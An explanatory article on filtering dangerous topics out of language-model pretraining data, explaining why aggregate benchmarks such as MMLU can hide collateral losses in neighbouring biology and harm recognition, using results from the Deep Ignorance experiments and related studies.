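# Why general benchmarks miss what training-data filtering removes, and how to measure the loss

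## Filtering training data and measuring its cost

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, and what it can answer depends heavily on what that collection contained. Some developers therefore remove text on subjects they regard as dangerous, such as the biology behind weapons, before training begins, so that the model never learns them. They still want the model to learn everything else, including enough biology to help a student with cell division. It is harder to check that the model has learned everything else than to check that it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

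### Pretraining and loss

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The developer splits the collection of text (the corpus) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, sentences like "insulin lowers blood sugar" make "sugar" more likely to come next in similar contexts, and after enough of them the model can answer a question about insulin.

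In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text, drawn from about 410 million documents. In a final phase, they trained the models on 50 billion more tokens, with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. This process produces a base model, which only continues text. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

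The number that pretraining pushes down is the loss, also known as cross-entropy. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it).

If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.05, it contributes 3.0, and a higher loss is worse. Computing loss requires only text, not questions, so an evaluator can do it for any subject with enough documents. One weakness of loss as a measure of knowledge is that it averages over every token, and most tokens in a biology article are ordinary English.

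### What a pretraining filter does

Training a chatbot to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and users can still reach it with cleverly worded prompts or a little extra training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this as the reason to filter the pretraining data. A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that removes text on a chosen topic before the model trains on it. Large developers report using such filters, usually without giving details.

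Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the topic to remove and biology as the nearby subject to keep. Medicine is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models small enough for a research budget learn medical facts but show too little dangerous ability to measure. Medicine is also about as hard to separate from biology as weapons biology is from ordinary biology.

A common design has two stages. In the version O'Brien and colleagues describe, the first stage is a keyword blocklist. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the topic they wanted to filter, checked the terms in another round, and dropped those that were just as common in general biology. That left 6,178 terms. A program then searched every document in the corpus for them. More than 90% of the corpus contained fewer than two blocked terms per document and went straight into the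 training data. This step took almost no compute because it only involved looking up strings.

Keyword blocklists also flag irrelevant documents. A medicine blocklist that includes "virus" will catch articles on computer security, and one that includes "dose" will catch gardening advice about fertiliser. The flagged documents therefore go to a classifier, a small neural network trained on labelled examples, which estimates the probability that each document is on the topic. The developer picks a threshold and removes documents that score above it. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, so a probability of just over 1% in any part of a document was enough to remove it. They preferred removing too much to letting the topic through. For some of their models they went further, skipping the classifier and removing everything the blocklist flagged.

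Rathi and Radford ran a classifier over the whole corpus instead of using a blocklist. One version classified documents and another classified single tokens. The token version can filter three medical sentences out of a long article on farming and keep the rest. It uses either loss masking, which keeps the medical words as context but doesn't train the model to predict them, or removal, which replaces each medical word with a placeholder.

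### Precision and recall

Every filter mistakenly removes some text outside its target topic and misses some text within it. For example, a medicine filter might remove 1,000 documents from a hypothetical corpus of 100,000.

| | Medical | Not medical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Kept | 175 | 98,825 | 99,000 |
| Total | 875 | 99,125 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of removed documents that were on the topic, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. Recall is the share of on-topic documents that the filter removed, here 700 of 875, or 80%. The model will learn some medicine from the 175 medical documents the filter missed.

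Moving the threshold raises either precision or recall and lowers the other. A more cautious setting might remove only 400 documents, 360 of them medical, which would raise precision to 90% and lower recall to 41%. Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.75 for the looser setting and 0.56 for the cautious one. Rathi and Radford set their thresholds where F1 was highest. That is a reasonable neutral choice for research, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a developer worried about weapons may care far more about missed documents than about wrongly removed ones.

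Precision also doesn't show which subjects the wrongly removed documents come from, which matters for measuring the loss. The 300 wrongly removed documents are only 0.3% of the non-medical text, but if all 300 are biology and the corpus held only 1,500 biology documents, the filter has removed a fifth of the biology. Such mistakes are likely to cluster in subjects close to medicine, because their vocabulary overlaps with it.

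Both figures depend on what counts as medicine. Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the subjects of the medical exams they planned to use as tests. It includes symptoms and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics. It excludes non-medical biochemistry and genetics, animal behaviour and, less obviously, psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. Under this definition a chapter on how the kidney cleans the blood is medical, so removing it counts as correct, though a biology teacher would disagree. Even a filter with perfect precision can therefore remove text that the developer would want the model to learn from.

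### MMLU, accuracy and cloze scoring

To measure what a model loses through filtering, a developer needs to train two models in the same way, a baseline model on all the data and a filtered model on the data the filter left. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language companion to the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, explains that they kept the model size and all training settings identical so that they could attribute any difference to the data. The developer then gives both models the same tests. These include general benchmarks because a filter could make a model safer simply by making it worse at everything.

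The usual choice is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure what models learn in pretraining. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for licensing exams. The test itself uses 14,079 of them, with at least 100 per subject. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Several subjects cover medicine and biology, including clinical knowledge, professional medicine, high-school biology and college biology. MMLU is an aggregate benchmark because developers usually quote one score averaged over the whole test.

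That score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so a model at 40% has covered only a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score: (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. Accuracy also counts each question as either right or wrong, so it can miss large changes in the probabilities the model assigns. If the probability of the correct option drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other three options end up at 0.2 each, accuracy doesn't change because the correct option is still the most probable.

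A language model that only continues text can still take a multiple-choice test. In the format that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the prompt shows the question with its four lettered options, sometimes after a few solved examples, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator counts the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's answer. The format tests both knowledge of the subject and the skill of matching an answer to a letter, and a small base model may lack that skill. A model can also rule out some options by comparing their wording, without knowing the subject.

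Cloze scoring avoids the letters. The prompt holds only the question, and the evaluator computes how probable the model finds the text of each answer as a continuation. For an answer made of several tokens,

score = Σ log p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens),

and the answer with the highest score wins. It is the loss again, applied to a few words at a time: leaving aside the adjustment for length, the model's choice is the answer that it predicts best. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, recommend the cloze format for smaller models, though they see the lettered format as increasingly competitive for larger ones.

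One problem with cloze scoring is that each additional token lowers the summed log-probability, which gives short answers an advantage. In a made-up example, a model is asked "What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?" and scores "carbon dioxide" at −4.2 and "oxygen" at −3.0, so it gets the question wrong on the raw sums. Divided by the number of characters (14 and 6), the scores become −0.30 and −0.50, and "carbon dioxide" wins. Every evaluator has to choose between raw and divided scores, and the choice can change the result.

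Another problem is that some phrases are likely in any context. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that an option's probability therefore reflects both how likely it is to be the answer and how likely it is as English. One remedy is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question. No correction works for an option like "none of the above", because its meaning depends on the other options, which the model can't see in a cloze test. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists this among the format's absolute limits. O'Brien and colleagues dropped such questions from their cloze test.

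### Three effects of a filter

The developer wants filtering to reduce the model's ability on the filtered topic. When asked how doctors treat a blood clot in an artery, the baseline model gives a sensible answer, but the medicine-filtered model should not be able to. Medical exam questions and loss on medical articles both measure this effect.

Collateral loss is a fall in any ability that the filter was not meant to remove. One form is the loss of neighbouring knowledge, meaning benign subjects close to the filtered topic. A biology student might ask how insulin gets sugar into cells, or how a virus that infects bacteria copies itself. Both are textbook biology, but much of what people write about insulin appears in articles on diabetes, and Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes virology. The filtered model may therefore have seen too little text on either subject to answer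 well, even though the developer meant to keep biology. The loss may not be even across biology, since photosynthesis has little to do with medicine and could be unaffected while cell signalling suffers.

The other form, harm recognition, is the ability to tell harmful text or requests from harmless ones, and it is harder to detect with exam questions. For example, a model that serves the public or screens forum posts for a company should flag advice telling people with diabetes to replace their insulin with herbal tea, but not advice to keep their insulin in the fridge. The model doesn't need to know how to treat diabetes to do this, but it does need some idea that stopping insulin is dangerous. The articles that warn against stopping insulin are medical articles, so the filter removed them along with the rest.

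Recognising harm also differs from recognising the topic. A model might sort medical text from non-medical text almost perfectly and still detect no difference in harm between the tea and fridge examples. Recognising the topic may be enough for a developer who only wants the model to decline every medical question, but it is not enough for one who wants the model to judge what other people write.

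Suppose a developer trains both models and finds that the baseline scores 60.1% on MMLU and the medicine-filtered model scores 59.9%. The developer reports that filtering left general ability intact. A reader deciding whether to rely on the filtered model would want to know whether it could have lost much of its knowledge of cell biology, or its ability to spot dangerous advice, and still have scored 59.9%.

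## Why the overall score can stay flat

A model whose MMLU score falls from 60.1% to 59.9% after filtering could still have lost a lot. The test has 14,079 questions (Hendrycks et al.), so that fall means about 28 fewer right answers. Suppose 100 of the questions are about cells. If the baseline gets 70 of those right and the filtered model gets 42, with no change elsewhere, those questions account for the whole fall. The model could also lose all ability to recognize harm without lowering the score, because MMLU has no subject on spotting dangerous advice.

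An overall score can stay flat because the loss affects too few questions to move the average, which is called dilution. It can also stay flat because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, because the text that replaces the removed text improves the model, or because the multiple-choice format makes real differences look smaller.

### Dilution

When one part of a test changes and the rest stays put,

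change in overall score = share of questions affected × change on those questions.

O'Brien and colleagues treat four MMLU subjects as biology-related: high-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics. Together they have about 700 questions, or about 5% of the test. A 10-point drop across all four would be a serious loss, but it would lower the overall score by only half a point.

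The result also depends on how the evaluator averages. One method pools all the questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. The other averages the 57 subject scores, so every subject counts equally. The four biology subjects carry 5% of the weight when questions are pooled and 7% (4 of 57) when subject scores are averaged.

| Fall across the four biology subjects | Overall fall, averaged by question | Overall fall, averaged by subject |
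|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 25 points | 1.24 | 1.75 |

If a model's accuracy fell 25 points in all four subjects, from 50% to pure guessing, its overall score would drop by less than two points. The same fall in virology alone, which has about 170 questions, would lower the overall score by 0.30 points if it is averaged by question, or 0.44 if it is averaged by subject.

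The same formula gives the largest loss consistent with a reported score. If biology makes up 5% of the questions and nothing else changed, a 0.2-point fall in the overall score means biology fell by at most 4 points on average (0.2 divided by 0.05). But a medicine filter is unlikely to damage biology evenly. If the damage falls on 200 questions about hormones, immunity and inheritance, the same 0.2 points could reflect a 14-point fall on those questions.

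### Cancellation

So far everything outside biology has stayed still. In practice, two separately trained models differ a little on every subject, and the overall change is a sum:

overall change = Σ (share of questions in subject k × change in subject k).

If biology falls by 10 points and the other 95% of MMLU rises by half a point, the overall score falls by about 0.02.

A medicine filter complicates this because MMLU also tests medicine, so scores in professional medicine and clinical knowledge should fall. If the medical subjects make up another 5% of the questions and the developer expects their scores to fall by 15 points, the overall score should drop by 0.75 points before any collateral loss. A drop of only 0.2 points would mean that scores in other subjects had risen, or that the filter had removed less medicine than the developer hoped.

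Averaging several benchmarks creates more chances for gains on one to cancel losses on another. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is a useful example because they published scores for a baseline and four filtered models on several tests. They wanted models that lacked biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and they tested for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on harmless material related to the dangerous kind.

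The strong filter removed every document that the keyword blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a classifier to review the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of documents. Of the remaining two models, one used the classifier in both phases and the other used it only in the main phase.

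To check for general damage, they used MMLU and three other tests. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The filtered topic was tested both with lettered options and in cloze form.

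| Model | Filtered topic, lettered | Filtered topic, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Mean of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
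| Classifier in main phase only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

In the bottom row, a 1.78-point gain over the baseline on LAMBADA almost exactly offsets a 1.76-point loss on MMLU. A small gain on PIQA then leaves the mean 0.17 points higher than the baseline's. A developer who reported only the mean would report a slight improvement, even though the model gets about 250 fewer MMLU questions right.

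Under the weak filter, MMLU barely changed (44.92% to 44.82%), while LAMBADA rose from 47.08% to 54.05%. That rise alone adds 1.7 points to the four-test mean. MMLU could have fallen by 7 points, to about 38%, without pulling the mean below the baseline's. The opening chart in the paper by O'Brien and colleagues uses this mean to measure general capability.

LAMBADA is an awkward test to include in such an average because its score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the filter. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished baseline further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, and its LAMBADA score rose by 9.71 points.

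The side experiment also has its own starting scores for the baseline and the weak filter, which don't quite match the main results. The baseline starts at 45.70% on MMLU and 51.87% on LAMBADA, while the weak filter's scores (44.74% and 54.10%) are almost the same as in the main results. By these figures, the weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.96 points, or about 135 questions, compared with 0.10 points, or about 14 questions, in the main results. It raised the LAMBADA score by 2.2 points rather than 7. Both comparisons appear to involve the same two trained models, so the near-zero fall on MMLU shouldn't be taken as exact.

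### Could biology explain the strong filter's fall?

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.71 points, or about 240 questions. These may have been biology questions, since the filter removed biology text.

The four biology-related subjects are unlikely to account for the whole drop. They have about 700 questions, so losing all 240 correct answers there would mean a 34-point fall in accuracy. Guessing still scores 25%, so the baseline would have needed about 59% in those subjects, well above its overall 45%. From a more ordinary 50%, a complete collapse to guessing would account for only 175 questions. If scores are averaged by subject, the explanation is barely possible. It would take a fall of 24 points in each of the four, which still means a collapse to roughly guessing in subjects that include photosynthesis and ecology. A 10-point fall in biology seems more plausible. It would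 account for 70 questions and leave about 170 from other subjects, a fall of 1.3 points across the rest of MMLU.

O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU to separate biology from other subjects. The first part, meant to cover knowledge largely separate from the text they removed, has 53 subjects and excludes high-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics. The second has only high-school and college biology, which they describe as benign knowledge worth keeping. They plotted the two scores as bars without printing the values, and concluded that there was "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities". The chart's axis runs from 20% to 60%, so a fall of about one point is hard to see.

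The split leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the questions on the filtered topic. That is fair for a score of knowledge worth keeping, but it means the chart doesn't cover the MMLU subjects closest to the filtered topic. The part without biology also includes professional medicine. O'Brien and colleagues found many papers on biomedicine and public health in a sample of the academic papers their filter had removed, so some of the missing answers could be medical ones, counted as general knowledge.

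Some of the fall may also be sampling error or ordinary variation between training runs. Using the classifier in the main phase spares text that the blocklist alone would remove, so any effect on MMLU should be positive. But among the models in the table that used the classifier in the final phase, the one that also used it in the main phase scored 0.91 points lower (43.91% against 44.82%). Among those with only a blocklist in the final phase, using the classifier in the main phase made almost no difference (43.16% against 43.21%). O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the milder main-phase filter generally reduces the damage to general tests, but it didn't on MMLU in either comparison. A difference of about a point between two single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

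Anyone with the computing power can settle the question about biology by running MMLU one subject at a time on the models the team released. These are the baseline and 17 others, including all four filtered models in the table. On the page for the baseline, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the team recommends starting with the models it studied most, which include the strong-filter and weak-filter models.

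### Replacement

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so other text had to make up for what the filter removed. They repeated some of the filtered data, making slightly more than one pass through it. To keep the amount of scientific text about the same in the final phase of the weak filter, they also swapped in documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved.

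Repeating the remaining training text can by itself raise scores on unrelated subjects. If a filter removes a fraction f of the text and the developer repeats the rest to restore the original total, each remaining kind of text appears 1 / (1 − f) times as often as before. For f = 8.42%, the model is trained on 9% more text in each of law, history and mathematics. A model learns less from repeated text than from new text, so scores won't rise in proportion, but a slight rise across the 95% of MMLU outside biology is enough to offset a large fall in biology.

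Replacing the filtered documents can do more to keep the overall score flat, because the developer chooses the replacements. The weak filter's replacements contained biological terms but weren't about the filtered topic, so they were the kind of text from which a model learns about neighbouring topics.

The results fit the idea that replacement helps. The strong and weak filters differed only in the short final phase, yet the model trained with the weak filter scored 1.61 points higher on MMLU and 6.76 points higher on LAMBADA. Among the models trained with the classifier in the main phase, using it again in the final phase was associated with gains of 0.75 points on MMLU and 2.95 on LAMBADA. But the classifier also kept text that a blocklist alone would have removed, so these comparisons can't separate the benefit of adding text from the benefit of removing less.

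A developer deciding whether to release a model may not care much where the gain came from, but someone studying what the filter did needs to know. Suppose a developer removes 1,000 medical documents and adds 1,000 pages from biology textbooks. The filtered model may get better at photosynthesis and ecology while it gets worse at insulin and inherited disease. Its average score on high-school biology could then stay the same, so a biology score can hide a loss just as an overall MMLU score can.

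### Guessing and answer format

A multiple-choice score counts lucky guesses along with knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g,

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g.

When k falls, accuracy falls by only (1 − g) times as much. With four options and blind guessing, g is 0.25, so a 20-point loss of knowledge lowers accuracy by 15 points.

Clues in the answer options raise g. On WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. For a model that guesses this well, the same 20-point loss lowers the score by about 11 points. If the loss covered the biology subjects of a test like MMLU, dilution would reduce the drop to about half a point overall. MMLU's clues may be weaker than those in WMDP-Bio, and real models don't follow the formula exactly. The filtered models' scores fell further on questions that three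 other models could answer from the options alone than on the rest, probably because the baseline scored higher on those questions.

A low starting score also limits how far the score can fall. If a baseline model gets 30% in college biology, where guessing gets 25%, the filtered model can lose everything the baseline knew and drop by only 5 points. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the baseline scored about 20 points above guessing on MMLU, so the 1.71-point drop under the strong filter, though small, was nearly 9% of that margin.

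MMLU with lettered options may measure almost nothing in smaller models. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), by the Abu Dhabi research institute TII and several partner teams, describes a competition on testing models early in training. It includes MMLU scores for models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters. The organisers saw only noise with lettered options, but got a clearer signal when the models completed the answer instead. Many filtering experiments use models of about this size because larger ones cost too much. The baseline and the filtered model could therefore both score close to the chance level of 25%, whatever the filter had removed.

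The test format also made a large difference to O'Brien and colleagues' main result. The strong filter lowered accuracy on the filtered topic by 7.6 points with lettered options and by 11.9 points in the cloze test. The filtered model lost 42% of the baseline's advantage over guessing in the lettered test and all of it in the cloze test. The two tests use different selections of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the filtered model stayed 10 points above guessing in the lettered test, where it could see the options together, which suggests that it got some answers by comparing them. If the same thing happens with benign biology questions, a lettered test will also understate collateral loss.

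Filtering might also remove exam questions from the training data, and a model with less practice at exams could do worse without knowing less, which would make a loss look larger than it is. The side experiment with extra multiple-choice training tested this by training both the baseline and the weakly filtered model on MMLU's own practice material, with the blocklist applied to it. On the filtered topic, each model gained about 2 points and the gap between them hardly changed, so lack of practice wasn't the explanation. On MMLU, both models got worse. The baseline lost 2.13 points and the filtered model lost 3.16, which widened the gap from 0.96 points to 1.99. O'Brien and colleagues were interested in the filtered topic and gave this result little attention, but it means that the apparent loss on MMLU from the weak filter doubled after a small amount of further training.

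### What a flat score does show

A flat score is fair evidence against broad damage. If a filter made a model worse at everything, there would be no unaffected questions to dilute the loss and no large group of improving subjects to offset it. A 5-point fall in every subject would appear as a 5-point fall in MMLU.

The other general tests show little sign of such damage. The strong filter removed more than 8% of the documents in the main phase, but HellaSwag scores stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline for all four filtered models. The largest fall on PIQA was 0.7 points. Some of the removed text was surely useful, but the models learned ordinary common sense about equally well without it.

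O'Brien and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that this surprised them and moved them towards thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their results support that view for general ability, but much less for biology close to the filtered topic, which makes up few of the questions in MMLU and essentially none in the other three tests. In the paper itself, O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious and warn that removing so much data may affect models in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

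It is also unclear how far the result carries over to stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they didn't try to compete with other models of the same size. A model that scores 45% on MMLU has limited specialist knowledge to lose, whereas one that scores 90% has learned many facts that appear in only a few documents, and a filter will remove some of those documents.

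## Sampling the removed text to predict the loss

A developer can learn a good deal about the damage before training any model by reading a sample of the removed documents. The sample shows which benign subjects the filter affected and roughly how heavily, so the developer knows which tests to build. The reading takes a few days, while O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

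### Drawing and sorting the sample

The developer starts with a random sample of removed documents, say 1,000, and labels each one by its subject and by whether it was on the filtered topic. The subjects need to be narrow, because a single label for biology would group photosynthesis with hormones.

Removed documents alone can't show what share of a subject the filter took. If 60 of the 1,000 are about cell signalling, that could be most of what the corpus held on the subject or a tiny part of it. So the developer also needs a random sample of the documents the filter kept. For any subject,

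share removed = (R × r) / (R × r + K × k),

where R and K are the numbers of documents removed and kept, and r and k are the subject's share of each sample. Suppose a filter removes 8% of all documents, and blood is the subject of 2% of the removed sample but only 0.1% of the kept sample. Then the filter removed 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.00092), or 63%, of the documents on blood. It's worth repeating the sum with tokens, since a research paper has many more of them than a forum post.

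The kept sample has to be much larger, because a narrow subject may account for only one kept document in a thousand. Reading 100,000 documents by hand is impractical, so a language model has to do most of the labelling while people check it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They sampled a million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used GPT-4 Omni to select any page remotely connected with harm, which left about 50,000. From these they chose pages to represent every kind of harm, then added some unrelated pages to make a set of 491. Two specialists labelled each page separately, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A balanced set like this is useful for checking a labeller, but estimating a subject's share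 of the text requires a plain random sample.

The choice of labelling model matters too. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' toxicity ratings of historical texts with human ratings. GPT-3.5 tended to rate toxicity too low, Claude 3 Haiku tended to rate it too high and was the most likely to refuse, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human ratings. But the comparison used only 15 human-labelled passages, which is too few to reveal a model's mistakes on an uncommon subject, and a few hundred would be safer.

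Sampling error is easy to calculate. If 60 of 1,000 sampled documents are on a subject, the subject's share of all removed documents is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. If none are, the share could still be as high as 0.3%, which is about 100,000 documents for a filter that removes 34.5 million.

### What the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist removed

The strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. They checked its keyword blocklist against two sets of labelled documents. The first consisted mostly of scientific papers on the filtered topic, papers on general biology, and versions of both rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The second added ordinary web pages. Recall was about 98% on both sets, but precision was 58% on the first and 44% on the second.

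Neither precision figure applies to the training corpus, because precision depends on how common the topic is. In the first set, 43% of the documents were on the topic, and in the second, 36% were. The topic is far rarer in a web corpus, so a filter of the same quality wrongly removes many more documents for each one it correctly removes.

The counts that O'Brien and colleagues published allow a better estimate. Their labelled web pages came from about 75,000 that the blocklist had flagged, and Llama 3.3 70B classified only about 8,500 of these, or 11%, as on topic. If those pages are typical of what the blocklist flags and Llama classified them correctly, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed, or about 31 million, were off topic.

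The first test set gives a rough estimate of how much biology the blocklist removed. The blocklist's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 6,900 of the 12,900 off-topic documents, or 53%. Most of those 12,900 were general biology, so a filter with 98% recall and 58% precision can still remove about half of the biology papers it screens. It should remove a smaller share of ordinary teaching material, because it flags any document with at least two blocked terms, and a long technical paper is more likely to contain them than a web page on cell division.

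The way the team chose its terms helps explain the figure. A term could stay on the blocklist if papers on the filtered topic made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, so up to 60% could come from general biology. The team published a random sample of 100 of its 6,178 terms. Many are names of viruses, cell lines or laboratory products, but some are general:

| Blocked term | Meaning | Benign text it can hit |
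|---|---|---|
| bioinformatics | computer analysis of biological data | university courses, software guides, job adverts |
| hematopoiesis | how the body makes blood cells | bone marrow, stem cells, anaemia |
| complement activation | a chain of reactions among blood proteins that helps destroy microbes | textbook chapters on immunity |
| in situ hybridisation | a way to see where a gene is active in a tissue | how embryos and flowers develop |
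| firefly luciferase | the enzyme that makes fireflies glow | bioluminescence, insect biology |
| nucleotide substitution model | a formula for how DNA changes over generations | family trees of birds or plants |
| vertebrate cells | cells of animals with backbones | comparisons of animal and plant cells |
| Ixodes ricinus | a common European tick | wildlife guides, advice for walkers |

A textbook chapter on blood could easily mention both hematopoiesis and complement activation, which is enough for the strong filter to remove it. The filter could also remove a course page on evolution for mentioning bioinformatics and nucleotide substitution models. Eight general terms in a sample of 100 would mean about 500 in the full list, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate.

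The paper's appendix describes the text removed from the final phase of training. Most of it came from general web pages and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, many of them on biomedicine, public health or virology. Among web pages and Wikipedia articles, a frequent mistake was removing non-technical writing about pandemics, such as pieces on the economic effects of COVID-19. On StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, most removals looked like mistakes.

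The team also printed two random documents from each of six sources, all removed by the weak filter, which means a classifier had confirmed the blocklist's decision. Six of the twelve are medical: Crohn's disease, hepatitis B, lung transplants, combined antibiotics, prostate cancer and amoxicillin. One is a question about a laboratory method for reading gene activity in single cells, and another is a popular article on deadly viruses. The other four, which have little or nothing to do with biology, are a news story on oil prices, an article on a basketball tournament cancelled in 2020, a programmer's question about disguising code, and some French translation exercises. Twelve documents spread evenly over six sources can't show how common each kind is, but they point to a possible loss that few people would think to test for. A model trained on data filtered for biology may know less about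 the sport and economics of 2020 and 2021, because so much writing about them mentions the pandemic.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They didn't measure accuracy on the training data because labelling large amounts of it would have taken a lot of work. Labelling a random sample of a few hundred documents would have given a usable estimate.

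They also trained a model with an extra-weak filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave some part of it a probability above 0.5, compared with 0.0105 for the weak filter. The extra-weak filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the final phase. The 0.94% is close to the share of the corpus that Llama's labels imply was on the topic (11% of 8.42%), but the two figures aren't independent because the team trained the classifier partly on those labels.

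The strong filter removed about 31 million documents that the extra-weak filter would have kept. Each contains at least two blocked terms, though the classifier rated it more likely off topic than on, so these documents are the best place to look for neighbouring knowledge. Outsiders can't easily search them because O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed text as a precaution. They released the extra-weak model but list its results as not included in the paper.

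### Who loses text under harm filters

Removed text can usefully be sorted by the people it mentions as well as by subject. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) drew five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The researchers classified the people as men or women, and as Western or post-colonial, with minorities such as African-Americans counted as post-colonial. Then they applied seven filters and counted the mentions that disappeared.

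| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list (HateBase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
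| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the first five filters, which look for harmful text, a group of women lost the most. The profanity-check classifier removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate for Western men. Occupation explains part of this. Among Western women, the harm filters most affected pornographic actors, though this wasn't one of the group's five most common occupations. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, but they don't target harm. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

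The harm filters also flagged different text. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so a sample of what one filter removed is of little use for predicting what another would remove. Some matches were plainly accidental, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how much text was lost, but they trained no models to see how the loss affected ability, and they counted only people well known enough to be in the database. Still, a model trained on text filtered this way would have seen fewer sentences about some women's careers. An evaluator could test for this with biographical questions, which they wouldn't think to ask if they looked only at subject labels like biology or history.

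With a harm filter, the developer also has to separate text that promotes harm from text that only discusses it. Mendu and colleagues found that pages promoting harm made up 2.1–4.1% of three web collections, and pages discussing it neutrally made up 3.4–10.6%. In their example, a keyword filter may flag a medical article on suicide prevention as toxic because it mentions self-harm.

### From text removed to ability lost

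Removing half the text on a subject doesn't necessarily halve a model's ability in it, because some facts are repeated far more often than others. The fact that plants take in carbon dioxide may appear in thousands of documents, so removing half of them should barely matter. But if the number of chromosomes in a rare fern appears in only one document, the model's knowledge of it depends on whether that document is kept.

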